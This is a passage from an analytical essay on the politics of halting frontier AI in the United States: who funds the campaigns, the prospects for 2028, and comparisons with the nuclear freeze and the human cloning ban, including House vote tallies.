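Public First has much more money, and its largest known donor, Anthropic, builds frontier AI. Amodei opposes a halt, which would cost Anthropic far more than audits would. Even if Carson's network takes no instructions from Anthropic, candidates who want the network's help know it asks for testing and audits, so they have a reason to propose those and no financial reason to go further.

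Whether Public First would support a candidate who favors a halt depends on the opponent. If the opponent rejected all regulation, the network might well help the candidate, who would presumably vote for audits too. In a Democratic primary against someone who wanted only audits, it would almost certainly prefer the rival. Democrats will decide in those primaries how far to go in restricting AI.

### Money for a halt and the plans for 2028

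People who want a halt have money, but they have mostly spent it on research, petitions and public campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the call to prohibit superintelligence, received cryptocurrency worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. American tax law forbids the institute, as a charity, to support or oppose candidates, but its donors could set up a separate political committee. With $20 million, that committee would be one of the larger political spenders on AI.

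Small donors are the other possible source. Bernie Sanders raised about $200 million for his 2020 presidential campaign, much of it in small donations. That total is nearly three times what the AI super PACs spent in 2026. His supporters gave for reasons other than AI, but a candidate who inherited even a quarter of that support could run on a ban in the 2028 primaries without money from technology investors.

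The existing groups all say they will return. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, said it was committed to a "multi-cycle effort", and promised that 2028 would show who really cared. Carson said his side had "showed our might". Their 2026 budgets would matter less in a presidential race, since Harris's campaign alone raised more than $1 billion in 2024. But the donors could easily give more.

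Anthropic's planned stock market listing could change the balance again. If its employees can sell shares at a company valuation of $2 trillion, selling a tenth of a percent of the company would raise $2 billion, almost 28 times what the AI super PACs had spent by November 6. Some of those employees believe AI could kill everyone and might want to fund a campaign to stop it, although most of their wealth would depend on the company being allowed to continue.

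## Two earlier demands to stop a technology: the nuclear freeze and the cloning ban

Twice in the half century before the argument over AI, a demand to stop a technology began with supporters in both parties and became mostly one party's cause. Democrats took up the nuclear freeze of 1980–84, and Republicans took up the attempt to ban human cloning in 2001–03. Large majorities of the public supported both demands, but neither became law in the form its supporters wanted.

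### The freeze campaign and its early supporters

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young disarmament researcher, told a meeting of peace groups that they should change their demand that America alone stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg thought most Americans would agree to stop if the Soviet Union had to stop too. As the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she then drafted a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which several peace groups published with her in April 1980. The groups wanted the two governments to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, though each side would keep those it already had.

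To look mainstream, freeze organizers put their headquarters in St. Louis and took resolutions to town meetings and city councils before approaching Congress. In the fall of 1982, ten states held referendums on the freeze, and voters in nine approved it. According to Wittner, polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed. Data for Progress found similar support, 68%, for an AI pause and a ban on superintelligence in 2026. But most people didn't want a nuclear freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead.

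Nearly every large religious body except the fundamentalist denominations endorsed the freeze. So did the AFL-CIO and 25 national unions, although some union members built weapons. Some Republicans also supported it. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon, a Republican and devout Baptist, proposed a freeze resolution with the Democrat Edward Kennedy in March 1982. That June the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one by 26 votes to 9 over Ronald Reagan's objections, with seven Republicans in favor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. The full House rejected the freeze in August by two votes.

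### The House vote of May 1983

After gaining House seats in November 1982, Democrats tried again. Speaker Tip O'Neill insisted the freeze was not a Democratic issue, much as Katherine Clark would say of AI in 2026. But all 214 members who voted on the freeze's side in one procedural vote in spring 1983 were Democrats.

The House passed the resolution on May 4, 1983, by 278 votes to 149. Democrats supported it by 218 to 43, and Republicans opposed it by 106 to 60. More than a third of Republicans voted for it, but opponents had spent much of the debate weakening the text. The debate lasted 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay (1983) in *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Under one amendment, a freeze would lapse unless the two countries agreed on actual reductions within a "reasonable, specified period of time". Under others, summarized in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*,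 America could keep modernizing and deploying its weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement, and could replace old weapons one for one even after that. Bob Michel, the House Republican leader, announced that "the pure 'freeze' has lost". The resolution didn't bind Reagan anyway.

Votes on the MX, a new long-range missile that carried ten warheads, were a better test of what members would stop. In December 1982 the House voted 245 to 176 to remove all $988 million for the missile from a spending bill. Reagan then won over some Democrats by accepting a bipartisan commission's advice to pair the missile with a more flexible position in arms talks. In July 1983, eleven weeks after the freeze resolution passed, the House refused, 220 to 207, to strike the missile from the defense bill, according to Voteview. Given the size of the House, at least 60 members must have voted for both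 the freeze in May and the missile in July.

The Republican-controlled Senate never passed the resolution. It set Kennedy's version aside by 58 votes to 40 in October 1983 and by 55 to 42 a year later.

### What Democrats kept, and how Reagan answered

The peace movement brought the freeze into the Democratic Party. Its activists had been influential in the party since the Vietnam War and had helped George McGovern win the 1972 presidential nomination. On the other side, the evangelical preacher Jerry Falwell, a Reagan ally, bought full-page newspaper ads against the "freeze-niks". So the parties already contained groups with strong opinions about the arms race, and the freeze gave them a new issue to fight over.

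All the major candidates for the 1984 Democratic nomination backed the freeze. In its platform, the Democratic Party (1984) promised that a new president would begin by pausing certain tests and deployments, but only "so long as the Soviets do the same". The pauses would lead to talks on a "comprehensive, mutual and verifiable freeze". The platform also promised retraining for defense workers who lost their jobs.

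Walter Mondale ran on the freeze and lost 49 states. If voters resembled the people polled in 1983, at least three in ten of them supported the freeze and still voted for Reagan. By 1988 the Democrats were instead asking for treaties with "significant reductions in strategic weapons", according to platform excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Have Right to Economic Justice* (1988).

The party gave up on freezing production and deployment but kept the demand to end testing. In 1992, long after the mass protests had ended, a Democratic Congress put a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests into a spending bill. Hatfield, a Republican, was a leading sponsor. President George H. W. Bush disliked the moratorium but signed the bill, partly because it funded a giant physics project in Texas. The United States then carried out no nuclear test explosions for more than thirty years.

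Reagan questioned who was behind the freeze campaign, saying in November 1982 that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. Trump's talk of a hoax and a conspiracy in 2026 was similar. But from April 1982 Reagan also said repeatedly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". After the House vote he called an immediate freeze "fundamentally flawed" and said he would keep negotiating for reductions (Reagan Library, 1983). A voter who feared nuclear war could reasonably prefer reductions to a freeze, which would have kept the number of missiles the same.

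Wittner, who sympathizes with the movement, credits it with pushing Reagan toward the arms treaties that Bernie Sanders now holds up as a model. He has some evidence. In the fall of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state that if things got "hotter and hotter", perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. But Reagan's horror of nuclear war owed little to protesters, and the important agreements came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. The movement probably made negotiating more attractive to Reagan, but without Gorbachev there might have been no agreements.

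### The cloning ban and the dispute over embryos

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. To clone an animal, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. The egg may then grow into an embryo. A doctor could in principle place a human embryo made this way in a womb to produce a baby, which is called reproductive cloning. In research cloning, scientists would instead take stem cells from the embryo in the hope of treating disease. Removing the cells destroys the embryo.

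Hardly anyone defended cloning babies. In a Gallup poll of May 2001, cited in National Journal's *What Cloning Has Wrought* (2001), 89% of Americans said that nobody should be allowed to clone humans. Congress had nevertheless failed to pass any ban in 1998, because Republican sponsors wanted to forbid both kinds of cloning and Democratic sponsors only the cloning of babies. The biotechnology industry's official support for the Democratic bill helped to stop the stricter Republican one. But after the Republican bill failed, the industry made no effort to get the Democratic one passed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003*.

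The same dispute arose again in 2001. Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, proposed up to ten years in prison for anyone who cloned a human embryo for any purpose. Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered an alternative that would have banned only cloning to produce a baby, and only for ten years. On July 31 the House rejected Greenwood's version and passed Weldon and Stupak's full ban by 265 votes to 162.

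Several people who later mattered in the AI debate voted for that ban. *Human Cloning Ban*, a record of members' votes from the anti-abortion group Human Life Action, lists Republicans John Thune and Mike Rogers in favor. Bernie Sanders, then Vermont's only representative, also voted for it. He was willing to join religious conservatives in criminalizing a line of research 25 years before his superintelligence bill.

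The table shows that the party split depended on exactly what a bill would forbid. The table includes a motion to rewrite the 2001 ban to permit research cloning, which ProPublica's *House Vote 303* records.

| House vote | Democrats, for–against | Republicans, for–against | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit research cloning, 2001 | 156–49 | 19–200 | Failed | ProPublica |
| Ban all human cloning, 2001 | 63–143 | 200–19 | Passed | Human Life Action |
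| Ban all human cloning, 2003 | 42–139 | 198–16 | Passed | ProPublica |
| Ban reproductive cloning only, 2007 | 190–31 | 14–182 | Failed (needed two thirds) | ProPublica |

In 2001, sixteen Democrats voted to protect research cloning or missed that vote, then voted for the full ban when it was the only ban left to vote on. Fewer Democrats voted for it two years later. In 2007, after winning control of the House, Democrats proposed their own ban, and nearly all Republicans voted against it because it left research cloning legal. By then each party had voted overwhelmingly to ban human cloning, but never for the same bill.

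### Leon Kass and the alliance with the left

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher at the University of Chicago, made the best-known case for the ban. *The Ethics of Cloning* (Kass, 2001), his testimony to a House subcommittee, gave four objections to cloning babies. Attempts would be unethical experiments on the child, since most cloned animals died and many survivors had serious defects. A clone would grow up in the shadow of the person it copied. Cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture. It would also give parents despotic control over who their children were.

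Making the technique safe would answer the first objection but not the third, which contains the argument from dignity. Kass argued that parents who conceive a child in the usual way accept whoever arrives, while people who design a child stand above it as a maker stands above a product, and that this degrades the child "no matter how good the product". The pro-human argument against rule by machines has the same form.

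Kass also thought people's disgust at cloning was evidence against it. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once repelled them. The obvious weakness in his case is that he gave no way to tell wise disgust from disgust at the merely unfamiliar.

His four objections apply to cloned babies, and he said that the objections to embryo research were separate. He still wanted to ban cloned embryos because he thought that once laboratories were making them, it would be too late to stop someone from using one to start a pregnancy. To enforce the popular ban on cloned babies, Congress would have to ban an earlier step that scientists and patients valued. Sanders and Greg Casar had the same problem with their list of "precursor" abilities, several of which also make AI useful.

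Some people on the left agreed with Kass's conclusion. Judy Norsigian, a feminist health writer, wanted a ban on cloned babies and a five-year moratorium on research cloning, partly because researchers would need eggs from large numbers of women. Some environmental groups feared that human cloning would lead to more engineering of plants and animals. The Center for Genetics and Society collected 100 signatures, some from supporters of abortion rights, for a letter asking the Senate for an indefinite moratorium on research cloning.

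The alliance was always fragile. Many liberal women's groups wouldn't endorse Norsigian's position because it put them on the same side as people who wanted to outlaw abortion. One supporter of a ban told National Journal that "when the Religious Right comes out, Democrats get scared."

### How the cloning ban became Republican and failed

The anti-abortion movement was the main force behind the ban. It had been part of the Republican coalition for two decades, and it had lobbyists, voters and a settled view of embryos before Dolly's cloning was announced. Douglas Johnson of the National Right to Life Committee told National Journal that the group's purpose was "precisely" to oppose the destruction of embryos. Catholic bishops spoke more broadly. Beliefnet's *Conservative Christians Hail Passage of Cloning Ban* (2001) quotes Cardinal William Keeler as saying that the ban showed "we can limit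 and direct our technological powers". But in negotiations, the protection of embryos was the one thing the movement wouldn't give up.

President George W. Bush supported the full ban and appointed Kass to lead a new council on bioethics. In November 2001 a Massachusetts company announced that it had made the first cloned human embryos, which lived only a few hours, as Johnson (2002) reported in *Human Cloning*. Supporters of the ban could now point to a real event. In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, sponsored the full ban with Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat. Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein sponsored the narrower ban, which some anti-abortion Republicans, including Orrin Hatch of Utah, preferred.

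By the spring of 2002 both bills were a few votes short of a majority. Brownback and Landrieu then tested support for a moratorium instead of a permanent ban, and that July Bush's council recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Neither attempt ended the deadlock. Bush had promised to veto any bill that permitted research cloning, and the university study *Case Overview, Human Cloning* noted that supporters of the research were fairly content with no law. The Senate never voted on either bill, and Congress has still not banned human cloning.

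Republicans continued to seek protection for embryos, and their 2008 platform called for a ban on cloning and on experiments with human embryos. But they largely dropped Kass's wider worry about designing and manufacturing children. He had told Congress that this began with in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors create embryos in a laboratory. In the 2024 platform, Republicans promised to support IVF and didn't mention cloning.

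### What the two cases suggest

A demand to stop a technology seems to need support from a group that is already powerful inside a party and has older reasons for wanting the stop. Peace activists wanted to end the arms race before Forsberg proposed the freeze, and the anti-abortion movement wanted to protect embryos before cloning was possible. Such a group brings money, volunteers and politicians, but it also changes the demand to suit its own aims, which is why the Democrats ended up supporting arms treaties and the Republicans ended up focusing on embryos. A group that adopts the demand to halt AI would probably change it too, and would accept less than a halt if its original aims were met.

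The president's position also matters, though perhaps less than it seems to. Most Republicans in Congress opposed the freeze, as Reagan did, and most Democrats opposed the cloning ban, which Bush supported. If that pattern held, Trump's hostility to a halt on AI would push the issue toward the Democrats. But the parties' views on abortion had already divided them over cloning in 1998, before Bush took office. A Democrat was president then, and every senator who voted to advance the Republican ban was an anti-abortion Republican.

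Public support did little for either cause. Opponents of the freeze proposed reducing weapons instead, and opponents of the full cloning ban proposed banning cloned babies but allowing cloning for research. They rarely had to defend the arms race or cloned babies. A politician who offers audits of AI instead of a halt is doing much the same. Reagan's alternative to the freeze eventually removed thousands of warheads, but the narrower cloning ban never passed.

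This comparison has limits. Kass thought cloning would be unusually easy to ban: the technique was well defined, few people could do it, hardly anyone wanted it, other countries were trying to prevent it, and the commercial interests were "for now, quite limited". Frontier AI clearly shares only one of these features, which is that few people can build it. Large contractors made nuclear weapons, but the government was the only lawful customer and could stop the work by not paying for it. AI companies sell to the public and borrow from private investors, so a halt would deprive them of a business worth trillions of dollars.

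The nuclear freeze and the cloning ban were chosen because they resemble a demand to halt AI, so they also can't show how often a party adopts such demands. Neither party adopted the campaign against an American supersonic airliner, for example. Congress ended funding for the plane in 1971, although President Richard Nixon wanted it and Boeing and its unions fought for the jobs. Environmentalists who feared damage to the atmosphere voted with people who thought the plane was a waste of money, and both parties split.
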